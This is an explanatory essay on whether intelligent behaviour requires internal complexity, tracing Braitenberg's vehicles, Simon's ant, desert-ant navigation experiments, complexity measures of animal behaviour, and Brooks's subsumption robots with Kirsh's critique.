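# Intelligence without internal complexity: simple agents, rich environments and what AI systems understand

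## The question and its terms

Cognitive scientists, roboticists and philosophers disagree about where intelligent behaviour comes from. One camp holds that a simple agent can behave intelligently because it acts in a rich environment, which supplies most of the order that an observer sees. The other holds that intelligence depends on the agent's internal organisation, either because nothing simple could produce the behaviour or because a simple thing that did produce it would not count as intelligent. The disagreement is older than current AI systems but bears on them directly, because people mostly judge a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) by the text it produces, and they differ sharply over what they can conclude from that text about the model's internal workings.

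### A cart with two wires

A machine with two wires is enough to raise most of the dispute. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described it in 1984 in *Vehicles: Experiments in Synthetic Psychology*, a short book of thought experiments about small carts that drive themselves. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* recounts that the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter had already built two real machines of this sort in 1948 and 1949. These robots, Elmer and Elsie, found their way to a lamp and around obstacles with what he called a two-cell nervous system.

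Braitenberg's cart has two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back, each driving one wheel. In the version he numbered 2b, the left sensor is wired to the right motor and the right sensor to the left motor, and more light on a sensor makes its motor run faster. *Braitenberg Vehicles as Computational Tools for Research in Neuroscience* (Shaikh and Rañó, 2020) works through the consequences. If a lamp is ahead and to the left, the left sensor receives more light than the right one, so the right wheel turns faster than the left and the cart swings left, toward the lamp. As the cart gets closer, both sensors receive more light, both wheels speed up, and the cart runs into the lamp.

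If motor speed is proportional to light, the right wheel runs at kL and the left wheel at kR, where L and R are the light on the left and right sensors and k is the strength of the wires. The cart therefore turns left at a rate proportional to k(L − R). It stops turning when L equals R, which happens when the cart points at the lamp. If it swings too far left, R exceeds L and the cart turns back.

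Braitenberg then varied whether the wires cross and whether light speeds a motor up or slows it down. That gives four carts, and he named the temperament of each.

| Wires | Effect of light on the motor | What the cart does | Braitenberg's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | Speeds it up | Turns toward the lamp, accelerates, hits it | Aggressive |
| Straight | Speeds it up | Turns away, slows down in the dark | Coward |
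| Straight | Slows it down | Turns toward the lamp, slows, stops near it | Lover |
| Crossed | Slows it down | Turns away, gathers speed as it leaves | Explorer |

Braitenberg's joking names have a purpose. In a passage reproduced in University of Sussex course notes, cart 2b hits light sources at speed, "as if it wanted to destroy them". An observer might talk like this because the cart reaches the lamp from many starting points, changes course when the lamp moves, and turns back towards it after being knocked sideways. An animal that wants something behaves in much the same way, and "it wants the light" is a short and fairly reliable way to predict what the cart will do next. Yet no part of the cart stores a goal, and Braitenberg reminded his readers that "there is nothing in these vehicles that we have not put in ourselves".

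Braitenberg's law of uphill analysis and downhill invention holds that it is harder to work out a machine's mechanism from its behaviour than to build a machine that behaves that way, because many different mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. Chialvo (2008), in *Emergent complexity*, quotes the psychological corollary: "when we analyze a mechanism, we tend to overestimate its complexity".

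Predicting a cart's behaviour from its wiring is not quite as easy as the lamp example suggests. Rañó (2012), in *A systematic analysis of the Braitenberg vehicle 2b for point-like stimulus sources*, gave the first mathematical model of the crossed-wire cart and found that a single point of light can produce complicated and unexpected paths, which depend on the cart's shape as well as its wiring. Braitenberg introduced these machines in 32 pages. Scott Hotton and Jeff Yoshimi later took about 250 pages to describe the meanders and spirals the machines can trace, according to UC Merced's *Little Vehicles Drive Big Ideas About Intelligent Behavior* (2024).

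### Terms

An *agent* is anything that receives inputs from its surroundings and acts on them, such as the cart or an ant. Its *environment* is everything outside it that supplies its inputs and that its actions change. Its *policy* is the rule that determines its actions from its inputs and anything it has stored. The crossed-wire cart's entire policy is to run each motor at a speed set by the light on the opposite sensor.

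*Internal state* is information that the agent carries inside itself from one moment to the next. The cart has none. Its motors respond only to the light falling on the sensors now, and if the lamp goes out, nothing in the cart records where it was. Such an agent is *reactive*. Suppose a builder gives the cart an internal state by adding a small switch that flips to left or right according to which sensor last received more light, and stays put in the dark. If the steering also depends on the switch in the dark, so that the cart keeps turning toward the side where the lamp used to be, then the switch is a *representation*, an internal state that stands for something in the environment and is used as such. A *world model* requires much more, namely enough internal information to predict how the environment changes when the agent acts. A cart with a world model could work out, before moving,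 how much light each sensor would receive after a quarter turn to the left.

The body makes it hard to draw the border between agent and environment. *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) counts the body as part of the environment, because a controller has access only to incoming sensor signals and outgoing motor signals. The paper describes one step of the loop with three probabilities. The world is in some state w, and the sensors turn it into a reading s with probability β(w; s). The policy turns the reading into a motor command a with probability π(s; a). Physics then turns the old state and the command into a new state w′ with probability α(w, a; w′). The product β · π · α gives the probability of the whole step, and repeating the step gives a history. The paper defines *behaviour* as the sequence of world states, without the sensor and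 motor signals. Two policies that move the body through the same sequence of world states therefore produce the same behaviour, even if their commands differ.

Whether a machine has a memory can depend on where we draw the line between agent and environment. *Embodied Neural Dynamics*, by Schöner, Faubel and colleagues, analyses the cart that Braitenberg called a lover in an environment with two equally bright lamps. The cart turns toward one lamp and sticks with it, ignoring the other. Which lamp it "chooses" depends on the direction it happened to face at the start. The cart's heading, rather than its wiring, records this choice, because facing slightly left makes the next turn go further left. If the body counts as part of the agent, the cart has a state, but if we draw the line as Montúfar and colleagues do, the cart is purely reactive and the state is in the world.

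### Three claims

People who argue about simple agents often conflate three claims that need separate defences. The *necessity claim* is that intelligent behaviour requires internal complexity. The *sufficiency claim* is that the right behaviour is intelligence, whatever is inside the agent. The *evidence claim* is that behaviour is good evidence of what is inside the agent.

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) quotes a passage in which the philosopher of language Michael Dummett comes close to the sufficiency claim. In his view, robots that behaved in all the ways essential to speakers of a language would have as good a claim to know it as human beings, "even though their internal mechanisms were entirely different". Someone who agrees can reject the evidence claim, because on this view very different mechanisms can produce the same behavior. They can also reject the necessity claim,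 because even a very simple robot would count as knowing the language if it managed the conversation.

Others accept the evidence claim but reject the sufficiency claim. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that instead of asking whether machines think, we ask whether one could pass for a person in typed conversation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes a behaviourist reading of this test, on which thinking is just behaving as if you think, from an inductive reading, on which passing is evidence of thinking. James Moor favoured the inductive reading. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* reports one attraction of this view, which is that he need not call a machine intelligent if it turns out to pass by looking up its replies in an enormous table. Good evidence is sometimes misleading, so this position does not need the necessity claim either.

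One can also consistently hold that conversation requires a great deal of internal machinery and, with Block, that the machinery must be of the right kind (he calls this doctrine psychologism). This position accepts the necessity claim without the sufficiency claim. However, the necessity claim implies a weak form of the evidence claim. If nothing simple can behave intelligently, then intelligent behaviour guarantees that there is something complex inside, but doesn't show what it is.

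Two light-seeking machines can follow matching paths even though they work quite differently inside. Cart 2b contains two wires, while the agent in *An active inference implementation of phototaxis* (2017) keeps running estimates of the light and of its own motor activity. The estimate of the light follows the sensor, the estimate of motor activity follows the estimate of the light, and the motor changes until the movement the agent senses matches the movement it expects. These estimates are internal states that stand for things, but an observer who saw only the machines' tracks could not tell which machine had them.

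Conversation can also mislead. Block describes Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist of the 1960s, a program of about two hundred lines that picked out keywords such as "father" and returned stock questions containing them. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block adds that the program rarely fooled people for long if they set out to probe it, which suggests that the evidence claim needs to specify who is testing and how hard. The carts also weaken the evidence claim. They count for less against the necessity claim, since its defenders can reply that driving into a lamp was never intelligent behaviour.

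### Four ways to be complex inside

"Internal complexity" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean the length of a full description of the agent's mechanism, including every rule, connection and stored entry. Montúfar and colleagues use a related measure when they count the units or adjustable parameters in a controller. It can also mean the number of internal states, or distinguishable conditions the agent can be in. The plain cart has one, and the cart with the switch has two. Finally, it can mean the amount of computation between input and action, or the agent's organisation, meaning which parts feed which and what each part does.

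A system can score high on one of these measures and low on another. A six-digit mileage counter has a million internal states, but a few sentences describe it completely. Two chess players could have identical policies, always making the same perfect moves, and still have opposite scores on description length and computation. One works out every possible continuation to the end of the game before each move. Its program would fit on a page, but the computation would never finish on any real machine. The other is a *lookup table*, a stored list with a ready-made output for every possible input. It needs one step per move, but its description would be too long for anyone to write down.

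Organisation is the hardest of the four to measure, and the carts show why the other three cannot replace it. The coward and the aggressive cart have the same parts, the same number of wires, the same single state and the same amount of work to do at each instant. They differ only in where the wires go, which makes one flee the things the other rams. Conversely, a large network with random connections needs a very long description, which has to list every connection, even though no part of the network need have a particular job.

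### The two arguments

The argument from interaction begins with the loop that Montúfar and colleagues described, in which behaviour depends on the agent's policy, its sensors and the physics. Physics limits what the agent can do, so a heavy body cannot reverse direction instantly, whatever signals its motors receive. Very many policies therefore produce the same behaviour, and the agent needs only enough machinery to select among the behaviours that its body and surroundings allow. For one family of neural networks, Montúfar and colleagues showed that a controller needs exponentially many parameters to carry out every conceivable policy, but can be drastically smaller if it only has to produce every behaviour open to a given body. In experiments with a six-legged walking machine, the smallest controller that worked was close to the size they had predicted.

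Animals may also get by with simple mechanisms. Shaikh and Rañó describe a simulated bat that avoided obstacles by steering toward the side with the weaker echo, with no three-dimensional model of its surroundings. *The Energy Homeostasis Principle* suggests that the complexity of behaviour may be "loaned from the environment". In its strongest form, the argument is that we should subtract what the surroundings contribute before crediting an agent with inner structure. What remains may be small for much of the behaviour that people take as a mark of thought, perhaps even in humans. *The Energy Homeostasis Principle* presents the claim about humans as a supposition, and nobody has done the subtraction for a person.

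The argument from architecture begins with a limit on reactive agents, whose actions depend only on present input. If two situations look identical to the sensors but call for different actions because of something that happened earlier, a reactive agent must treat them alike, so it will go wrong in at least one of them, however it is tuned. To act correctly in both, an agent has to carry some information forward. Schöner and Spencer (2016), in *Foundations of Dynamic Field Theory*, give this as their reason for going beyond Braitenberg's wiring, and point out that nervous systems have internal loops that keep a decision active after the input has gone.

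Briegel and De las Cuevas (2013) argue in *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence* that more complex behaviour seems to arise when an agent can evaluate a situation before it acts, which requires it to recall a memory without the memory triggering a movement. A reflex circuit cannot do this by definition. Braitenberg also seems to have been drawn to more complex agents. In Shalizi's retelling, *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy*, the later carts in Braitenberg's book acquire thresholds, learned associations and finally circuits for prediction. Even if a simple agent did match the behaviour, defenders of architecture could still object that the way it did so might disqualify it.

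Those who explain intelligence through interaction with the environment can answer the objection about memory with an idea that also comes from Braitenberg. An agent can store information outside itself by leaving marks in the sand and reading them when it returns, so it can respond to the past while acting only on present input. Brown University's *Braitenberg's "Vehicles"*, notes for a robotics class, suggests that this works better for some tasks than for others. Notches in trees work well for retracing a path through a forest, but it is more convenient to remember which plants are poisonous.

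## Simon's ant and what real ants carry inside

Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found AI research, gave the argument from interaction its best-known example. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996), first published in 1969, he describes an ant going home across a beach shaped by wind and waves. The ant angles to the right to ease its climb up a small steep dune, goes around a pebble, and stops to meet another ant. Simon sketches the path and shows it, unlabelled, to a friend, who might take it for the track of a skier, the course of a boat sailing upwind between shoals, or even a student's search for a proof in geometry.

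The ant knows roughly where home is but cannot see far ahead, so it deals with obstacles as it reaches them. The beach makes the ant's path crooked, and another small creature with the same home would follow much the same route. Simon imagines a machine with an ant's size, gait and senses that follows a few rules, such as trying to climb steep slopes obliquely and trying to go round impassable obstacles. He doubts that it would behave very differently from the ant. His hypothesis is that an ant "viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple", and that its behaviour looks complicated mostly because its surroundings are.

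Simon meant this as an empirical claim. We can test it by assuming that the ant has a few simple properties and checking whether they explain what it does on this beach and similar ones. The complexity of the ant's cells is not evidence against the claim, since a machine without cells might move in the same way. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the program that imitated a psychiatrist, thought this kind of abstraction was dangerous. Weizenbaum (1975) used the ant passage as an example of science deliberately distorting reality and then accepting the distortion as a complete account. This is a fair criticism of people who forget the qualification "viewed as a behaving system", but Simon did include it.

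Two of the ant's rules, climbing obliquely and going round things, are reactive. The third, heading for home, requires a sense of where home is, which Simon grants the ant without explaining it. If the nest gave off a light or a smell that reached the whole beach, this rule would be as simple as the wiring of Braitenberg's light-seeking cart. Otherwise, the ant would have to carry information about where home is.

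### People, and where to put their memory

Simon then made the same claim about human beings, with two hedges. He limited it to thinking, leaving out "glands and viscera", although he believed it held for the whole person. He also proposed treating the information in a person's memory "less as part of the organism than as part of the environment".

That leaves a short list of limits on the agent's side. People think more or less one thought at a time, hold about seven familiar items in short-term memory, and need about five seconds to store a new one for longer. Simon's evidence comes partly from a puzzle in which each letter of DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT stands for a digit, and D is 5. The other nine letters can take the remaining digits in 9! = 362,880 ways, and someone who spent a minute on each would need about three years of forty-hour weeks. Solvers with pencil and paper can finish in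 about ten minutes because they start with the right-hand column. Since 5 + 5 = 10, T must be 0, which rules out every assignment with another value for T. Simon's search tree for this method has 68 branches. The columns of the sum account for most of the order in the solver's steps, much as the dunes do for the ant's path.

Chess shows how much Simon's claim depends on the second hedge. Adriaan de Groot showed players positions from real games for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild the boards. Masters placed 20 to 24 pieces almost without error, while weak players got hardly any right. When the pieces stood at random, masters did only marginally better than weak players. Simon concluded that masters remember familiar relations among pieces, learned over years of play. His accounting assigns this skill to the environment, so the master and the novice are nearly the same simple agent.

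Counting memory as part of the environment makes Simon's claim about people much weaker than his claim about ants. The beach exists independently of the ant, and Simon attributed the path to the beach because a different creature would take the same route across it. No one else can use a chess master's memory. Measured by description length, a person with a lifetime of stored patterns is very complex, and reclassifying those patterns as environment does not shorten the description. The same reclassification would turn the lookup-table chess player into a tiny reader in an enormous environment, and some people now treat a language model's training text as its environment in a similar way. Simon's thesis survives in a weaker but still interesting form, in which the fixed machinery of thought has few properties of its own and people learn the rest.

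Agre and Horswill, in *Lifeworld Analysis*, trace the difficulty to Simon's work with Allen Newell, which defined the "task environment" as the choices and outcomes that a problem presents. That definition suits chess and theorem-proving, where people can try a step in their heads as well as on a board or on paper. It fits physical activity poorly, because actions have uncertain outcomes and it matters whether a step is imagined or carried out.

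### How desert ants get home

Experiments on ants can settle how much of their behaviour comes from inside the ant and how much from its surroundings. The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* lives on Tunisian salt pans that are flat and almost without landmarks. It forages alone and lays no scent trails, so collective behaviour plays no part in its foraging. According to *Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants*, a single foraging run can cover more than a kilometre and last more than an hour. The outward path winds a great deal, although there are almost no obstacles. When the ant finds food, it runs more or less straight back to a nest entrance that it cannot see.

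No reactive agent could do this, because two ants from nests on opposite sides of a patch of salt can find food at the same spot, under the same sky, and have to run home in opposite directions. Ants solve this by path integration, which means keeping a running record of their direction and distance from the nest based on their own movements. According to Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, they get direction from the light of the sky, the earth's magnetic field and the wind, and distance from the number of steps and the apparent flow of the ground beneath them.

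A small sum shows what the ant must store. Let x be its distance east of the nest in metres and y its distance north, both starting at zero. It walks 30 m east, 60 m north, 10 m east and 30 m south, so its record goes from (30, 0) to (30, 60), (40, 60) and finally (40, 30). Home is 40 m west and 30 m south, which makes a straight run of √(40² + 30²) = 50 m, after an outward walk of 130 m. In general, a step of length s in direction θ, measured anticlockwise from east, changes the record like this:

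x → x + s cos θ
y → y + s sin θ

The ant's brain may use different coordinates, but it must store at least two quantities. It can forget the route, because every route ending at the same place leaves the same record. The rule takes two lines to write, but an ant that knew its position to the nearest metre anywhere within 100 m of the nest would need about 31,000 internal states.

Moving the ant shows that the record is inside it. As *Insect navigation* (2010) illustrates, an ant picked up at the food and set down elsewhere walks parallel to the line from food to nest and ends up where the nest would have been if the ant had not been moved. Voegeli and colleagues report that an ant carried from the food directly to its own nest entrance, with the smell of the nest around it and nestmates running in and out, still hurries away in the direction that would have led home from the food. The record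 returns to zero only once the ant is inside the nest.

In 2006, biologists from Ulm and Zurich tested whether the ants measure distance by their steps. They trained ants to walk 10 m from the nest to a feeder along a narrow metal channel with a plain sandy floor, and caught them at the feeder. They lengthened some ants' legs by gluing on pig bristles and shortened others' by cutting them at mid-shin. Then they gave each ant some food, moved the ant to a parallel channel, and noted where it stopped running and began to search for the nest. There were 25 ants in each group.

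| Legs on the way home | Average stride | Median distance at which the ant searched | Walking speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 13.0 mm | 10.20 m | 0.31 m/s |
| Stilts | 14.8 mm | 15.30 m | 0.29 m/s |
| Stumps | 8.6 mm | 5.75 m | 0.14 m/s |

A normal ant covers 10 m in about 770 strides. The same number of strides covers 6.6 m on stumps, a little more than the ants ran, and 11.4 m on stilts, far less than the 15.30 m observed. The biologists attributed the gap on stilts to speed, because ants take longer strides when they run faster. They raised the prediction to 14.25 m by assuming that the ants on stilts could have run much faster than the measured 0.29 m/s. That correction is the weakest part of the experiment, but other evidence largely makes up for it. An ant that timed its journey would have stopped short on stilts, since the stilts slowed it slightly. And when the same ants later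 made the whole trip on their altered legs, they searched at 10.55 m on stilts and 10.25 m on stumps, as expected if their outward and homeward strides were the same length.

Simon's beach had dunes, which make it harder for an ant to calculate its way home. Ten metres up a 30-degree slope moves an ant only 8.7 m across the ground, so a plain step count would put the nest in the wrong place. *Desert ants do not acquire and use a three-dimensional global vector* (Grah, Wehner and Ronacher, 2007) reports that ants that have walked over hills still get home accurately on level ground, so they must correct for the slope. But the ants kept little record of the hills themselves. Those trained on ramps were far readier to climb or descend a ramp than those trained on the flat, but they did not look for ramps at the right distance or make up for a descent that the experimenters forced on them.

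Ants can do more with such records than go home. They keep the reversed home vector, which leads from the nest to the food, in long-term memory for days. Voegeli and colleagues trained ants to visit feeder A, 4.5 m from the nest, and feeder B, 5.7 m away in a direction 45 degrees to one side. They then removed the food from A and let each ant search in a channel running towards B's position and away from it, with walls that hid all landmarks. No ant had ever walked from A to B. Of 60 ants, 40 first turned back on B's side, compared with 30 expected by chance, and their searching then shifted toward B. The ants' errors are better evidence that they were searching for B. The channel walls hide most of the sky, which skews the ants' compass by an amount that depends on the time of day. This should have made B seem too near at some times and too far at others, and the ants' searches were off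 in the same direction.

Voegeli and colleagues think the ants need only two stored vectors and the running record to make new shortcuts of this kind, which psychologists have often treated as proof of a mental map. The ant recalls the vector for B and walks until its running record matches. In the coordinates of the sum above, with A due east, A is at (4.5, 0) and B at (4.0, 4.0), about 4 m apart. *The internal maps of insects* similarly argues that a small set of mechanisms, with memories for vectors and for views, explains most of what insects do, though some experiments still hint at something more map-like. The ant's running record is a representation, since it stands for the ant's position and steers it, but nothing so far requires the ant to have a world model.

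Ants also use their surroundings, as defenders of interaction would expect. *How the desert ant Cataglyphis fortis uses its nest hill for homing* reports that colonies on bare salt pans build taller nest hills than colonies in places with more to see, and that the ants use the hills as landmarks. An ant's internal record of where its nest is becomes less accurate with distance, and the hill makes up for these errors, but only once the ant is near it.

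### Measuring the complexity of behaviour

Simon judged the ant's path by eye. Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér (2023), in *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results*, measured the complexity of animal behaviour using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given sequence. No method can calculate this exactly for every sequence, so they estimated it by running a huge number of small random programs and counting how often each sequence came out. If a fraction m of the programs prints a sequence, its complexity is roughly −log₂ m, so a sequence printed by one program in a thousand scores about 10 bits, and one printed by one program in a million scores about 20.

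They applied the measure to records from Zhanna Reznikova and Boris Ryabko's experiments with red wood ants and a related species in a branching maze. A scout found syrup at the end of one branch, returned to its foraging team, and stayed in contact with them before they set out. The contact lasted 90 seconds on average when the route was six left turns, 135 seconds when right and left alternated, and 220 seconds for the irregular route right, right, left, right, right, right. Across 15 routes, contact time had a correlation of 0.82 with estimated complexity and 0.62 with Shannon entropy, which here reflects only the balance of left and right turns. Longer routes are both more complex and slower to pass on, which accounts for some of the correlation, but length can't explain the differences among the three routes above, which all have six turns.

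The experimenters chose where to put the syrup, so the complexity of the route came entirely from the maze. Regular routes took less time, which suggests that the ants exploit the regularity. The measure cannot show how they do this, or whether the time is saved in the scout, in its listeners or in the exchange between them. Zenil and colleagues conclude that ants use the complexity of their environment in an internal decision process, but the figures do not show such a process.

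Their fruit-fly data come closer to isolating the animal. Flies held in place in a flight simulator, facing a blank white screen, made left and right turns that were further from random than those of flies that had a stripe or a pattern to steer by. Since the screen had no structure, the structure in the turns had to come from the fly or its tether. The argument from interaction recommends removing the environment's contribution in this way, and here some structure remained. The third data set shows the limits of the method. In it, rats had to choose the hole that a computer opponent did not expect. Against the strongest opponent their choices looked random, which gives a high score, but coin tosses would score as high. Zenil and colleagues suggest that the rats were working to simulate randomness by keeping track of their recent choices, which the score alone cannot confirm.

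The definition of Kolmogorov complexity, written K, makes Simon's point precise. One way to print an agent's path is to write down the agent, its environment, any chance events and the number of steps, and then run them together. The shortest program can be no longer than that, so, up to a small constant,

K(path) ≤ K(agent) + K(environment) + K(chance events) + K(number of steps)

If the path is complex, at least one term on the right is large, but the inequality doesn't determine which. So Simon was right that a complicated path doesn't prove that the ant is complicated. The inequality also sets no minimum for the agent when the path is simple, as the straight run home is. A marble rolling down a faint slope would leave the same line. If someone moved both from the start to another part of the salt pan, the marble would roll to the nearest low point, while the ant from the worked example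 would walk 50 m roughly south-west and start searching for its nest.

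## Brooks's robots without a central model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought Simon had moved on from his ant too soon. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) credits Simon with seeing that an animal's surroundings account for much of what it does, but complains that within two pages Simon had reduced the study of people to letter arithmetic. From 1984 Brooks's group built small mobile robots and ran them in ordinary offices, where people walked about and moved the furniture, to find out how much a machine needs inside it to cope there.

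### Sense, model, plan, act

Earlier robots followed a process that Brooks calls sense-model-plan-act. Sensors collect data, and a perception program turns it into a model of the surroundings. A planner then searches the model for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and the motors carry out the plan. The planner deals only with the model and can ignore the actual world. Shakey, built at SRI in California in the late 1960s, worked this way, as did the Cart at Stanford and Hilare in Toulouse.

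All three relied on large computers outside the robot and on surroundings that people had at least partly prepared. They were still extremely slow, mostly because perception and model-building used up the computing time. Their models also went out of date. Shakey's experimenters sometimes moved a block in secret, and the robot might discover this only later, if the block mattered to what it was doing. The Cart lost track of its position when shadows moved with the sun.

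Brooks's alternative was to sense more often and store less. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) argues that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail. In older robots, perception, modelling and planning were separate modules, and none could make the robot do anything without the others. Brooks instead built modules that each linked sensors to motors and produced some behaviour unaided, such as avoiding obstacles. He stacked these modules in layers that all ran at once, and called this the *subsumption architecture*.

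### Allen, layer by layer

Allen, the group's first robot, had sonar to measure distances and a record of how far its wheels had turned. Its lowest layer kept it away from things. The layer treated every sonar echo as a push away from whatever had returned it, with a strength that fell with the square of the distance, and added the pushes together:

total push = −Σ uᵢ / dᵢ²

Here dᵢ is the distance to the i-th object and uᵢ is an arrow of length one pointing toward it. Suppose a person stands half a metre north of Allen and a wall is one metre to the east, with everything else too far away to matter. The person produces a push of 4 to the south and the wall a push of 1 to the west, so Allen moves south and slightly west. If the total is below a threshold, Allen stays put. With this layer alone, Allen would sit in the middle of a room until somebody approached, then move away. A separate reflex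 stopped it whenever it was moving forward and something was right in front of it.

The second layer made Allen wander. About every ten seconds it chose a random heading, treated it as a pull, and added it to the pushes from the first layer. Suppose the heading is north and the pull has strength 3. While the person is half a metre away, the total still points south-west and Allen backs off. If the person retreats to one metre, their push drops to 1, the total becomes 2 north and 1 west, and Allen sets off to pass them on the left. The motors received this total instead of the first layer's own output. Brooks's group did not have to change the avoidance layer, whose pushes now fed the wandering layer, and the halting reflex still worked as before.

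The third layer used the sonar to look for distant places and steer toward them. Its heading replaced the random one and went through the same addition, so an obstacle could still push the robot off course. The lower layers did not report the detour, so the third layer used the wheel record to work out where Allen had actually gone and issued a corrected heading. Because its top layer chose a destination and kept to it, Allen was never a purely reactive agent.

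One layer overrides another by tapping its wires. Each layer is a network of finite state machines, simple devices that are always in one of a few states and change state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. When a higher layer sends a message through a suppressing tap, it replaces the lower layer's message. An inhibiting tap only blocks the lower layer's message. In the version Brooks described in 1990, the effect lasted for two ticks of a clock, or about 0.08 seconds on most of his robots, so a higher layer had to keep sending messages to stay in control, and control returned to the lower layer soon after they stopped.

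Programs like this can be tiny. Tom and Jerry, two toy cars with four one-bit sensors each, ran three layers on a single chip of 256 logic gates. One layer made a car chase moving objects and another stopped it before it hit them, so it appeared to follow them at a distance, although no part of the program specified this.

### Genghis and Herbert

Genghis was a one-kilogram robot with six legs and twelve motors. Brooks's group built its control network in layers, adding each one without altering those already working. The bottom layer let Genghis stand, and the next let it walk without sensing anything. Further layers used the forces on its legs to adapt to rough ground and step over obstacles, and used its whiskers to detect obstacles in time to lift its feet. At the top, infrared sensors made it walk only when a person was near, and then follow that person. Genghis had no central record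 of its position or posture, or even of where any one leg was. Brooks believes this distributed control made Genghis robust on rough ground, but the centrally controlled robot he compares it with is imaginary.

The robot Herbert took empty soda cans from people's desks. Jon Connell programmed it to keep no information for longer than three seconds and to pass no messages between its behaviour modules. The modules coordinated by sensing the effects of each other's actions. When a laser scanner detected something shaped like a can, the module attached to it drove the robot until the arm was lined up. The arm module monitored the wheels and began to search when they stopped. When something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, the hand closed. If a person handed Herbert a can, it would therefore grip the can and retract its arm exactly as if it had found the can itself.

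Herbert followed rules such as "when passing through a door southbound, turn left", with one set for the way out and another for the way back. The gap between its fingers selected the set, so when it was holding a can, Herbert did not need to remember that the search was over. However, the knowledge of the building was in Connell's rules, which are part of the agent. A desert ant's running record will take it home from wherever it finds food, while Herbert's rules could bring it back only through the kinds of doorways Connell had planned for.

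According to Brooks, Herbert found cans in tens of trials, picked them up more than a hundred times and navigated for many hours, but it did the whole job only once, in a final run. He blames the hardware, because its chips worked loose after an average of fifteen minutes or less. People who watched Herbert in a real office still thought it was planning paths and building maps, but it did neither. Braitenberg had predicted this kind of mistake.

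### A conclusion and a hypothesis

In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), Brooks concluded from his robots that explicit representations and models of the world "simply get in the way" at very simple levels of intelligence. His much bolder hypothesis was that representation is "the wrong unit of abstraction" for building the bulkiest parts of any intelligent system, which would include most of a person.

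The robots support the conclusion fairly well. Brooks reports that Allen outperformed the Cart on comparable tasks with much less computation, though the two had different sensors. The hypothesis goes well beyond anything the robots did, and Brooks supports it with an argument from evolution. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects only 450 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. He argues that if moving and sensing took nearly all of that time to evolve, they must be the hard parts, and reasoning must be "rather simple" once an animal has them.

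Brooks anticipates the objection that evolution moved quickly once symbols appeared because symbols were the breakthrough. He answers that robots built around symbols had performed worse than his own. That is a good reason to think symbols are useless to a machine that senses badly, but it doesn't show that a machine that senses well can do without them. The time evolution took is also weak evidence of difficulty, because evolution had no goal of producing reasoning, which may have been of little use.

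Many readers took Brooks to be rejecting all internal representation. In a history of *Intelligence without Representation*, Jordanous (2020) points out that Brooks did not directly define "representation" in that paper. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks said it was invalid to criticize him for rejecting all representation. He did reject explicit representations of goals and the traditional schemes, in which a central store holds an objective description of the world for a general reasoner to manipulate. He accepted "partial models of the world" in whatever form a task requires, and said that a robot might sometimes need a map.

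His student Maja Matarić had already built one that did. Her robot Toto followed walls and corridors using sonar and a compass. Whenever it recognised a new landmark, an unused cluster of state machines began to represent that landmark and linked to the clusters for neighbouring ones. A person chose a destination by pressing a button that excited its cluster. The excitation spread from neighbour to neighbour until it reached the cluster for Toto's current location, where it gave the direction of the shortest route. The clusters also predicted which landmark should come next, and Toto used these predictions to work out where it was when it got lost.

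Toto's map is a representation, and since it supports predictions about what the robot will meet as it moves, it is also a small world model. So Brooks disagreed with traditional AI about the form of the model, which is a narrower disagreement than his titles suggest. He did not see this as a retreat. He dismissed designs that put a symbolic planner on top of reactive layers, saying that they only postponed the planner's limitations a little, and he denied that he had been exaggerating for effect. He also expected his approach to explain human intelligence. A theorem by Jonathan Richens and colleagues has since made it partly a mathematical question whether a general agent can do without a world model.

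### Kirsh: representation traded for control

*Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (Kirsh, 1991), a reply by the cognitive scientist David Kirsh, appeared in the same volume of the journal as Brooks's paper. Kirsh had finished his revisions by January 1988, so he was responding to the early robots, not to Toto. He describes Brooks's theory as one in which "representation can be exchanged for control". A creature can manage without a model if it looks in the right place at the right moment and switches the right activities on and off. Its designer has to find the cues it should look for. In an office where all the doors have right angles, a top right corner and a bottom left corner in suitable positions may be enough to identify a door, so the robot need not work out any shapes.

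Jigsaw puzzles show how far this can go. A piece that fits will still fit whatever else the player places, so the player never has to think ahead. Someone who can't decide between five similar pieces can try one and see where it fails. Kirsh calls such activity *situation-determined*. The player still has to look carefully, and what they look for depends on what they have just tried, so Kirsh thinks a simple list of stimuli and responses could not describe the activity.

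The trade works, on his account, if the creature can perceive enough cues from where it stands and its moves have no irreversible bad effects. Making tea meets these conditions only in part. Pouring and stirring are situation-determined, but someone has to work out beforehand how many people are coming and whether there are enough cups. Arranging the tray depends on things that can't be seen by looking at it, such as which items are still to come, how well they will stack, and how steady everything must be on the way to the parlour. Kirsh gives other everyday examples, such as estimating how much paper a parcel needs, following a new recipe, or dealing with people whose next move one has to predict. A person who hears that a friend has broken both legs in a car accident will expect somebody on crutches and recognise the friend from a distance. A purely perception-driven creature could not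 form that expectation, because no cue in the street could prepare it.

Kirsh prefers to argue about concepts rather than representations, because he thinks Brooks's robots already have many representations in a loose sense: their wires carry signals that vary with things in the world. For Kirsh, a creature has a concept if it can pick out a property that several things share and consider whether other things might have it too. Someone with the concept *red* can think about red paint without having any in front of them. The edges that a vision program extracts from an image are representations but not concepts, since only the next stage of vision can use them. Kirsh thinks intelligent agents need both representations and concepts, and that concepts are either necessary for certain kinds of perception, learning and control or make them much easier to compute.

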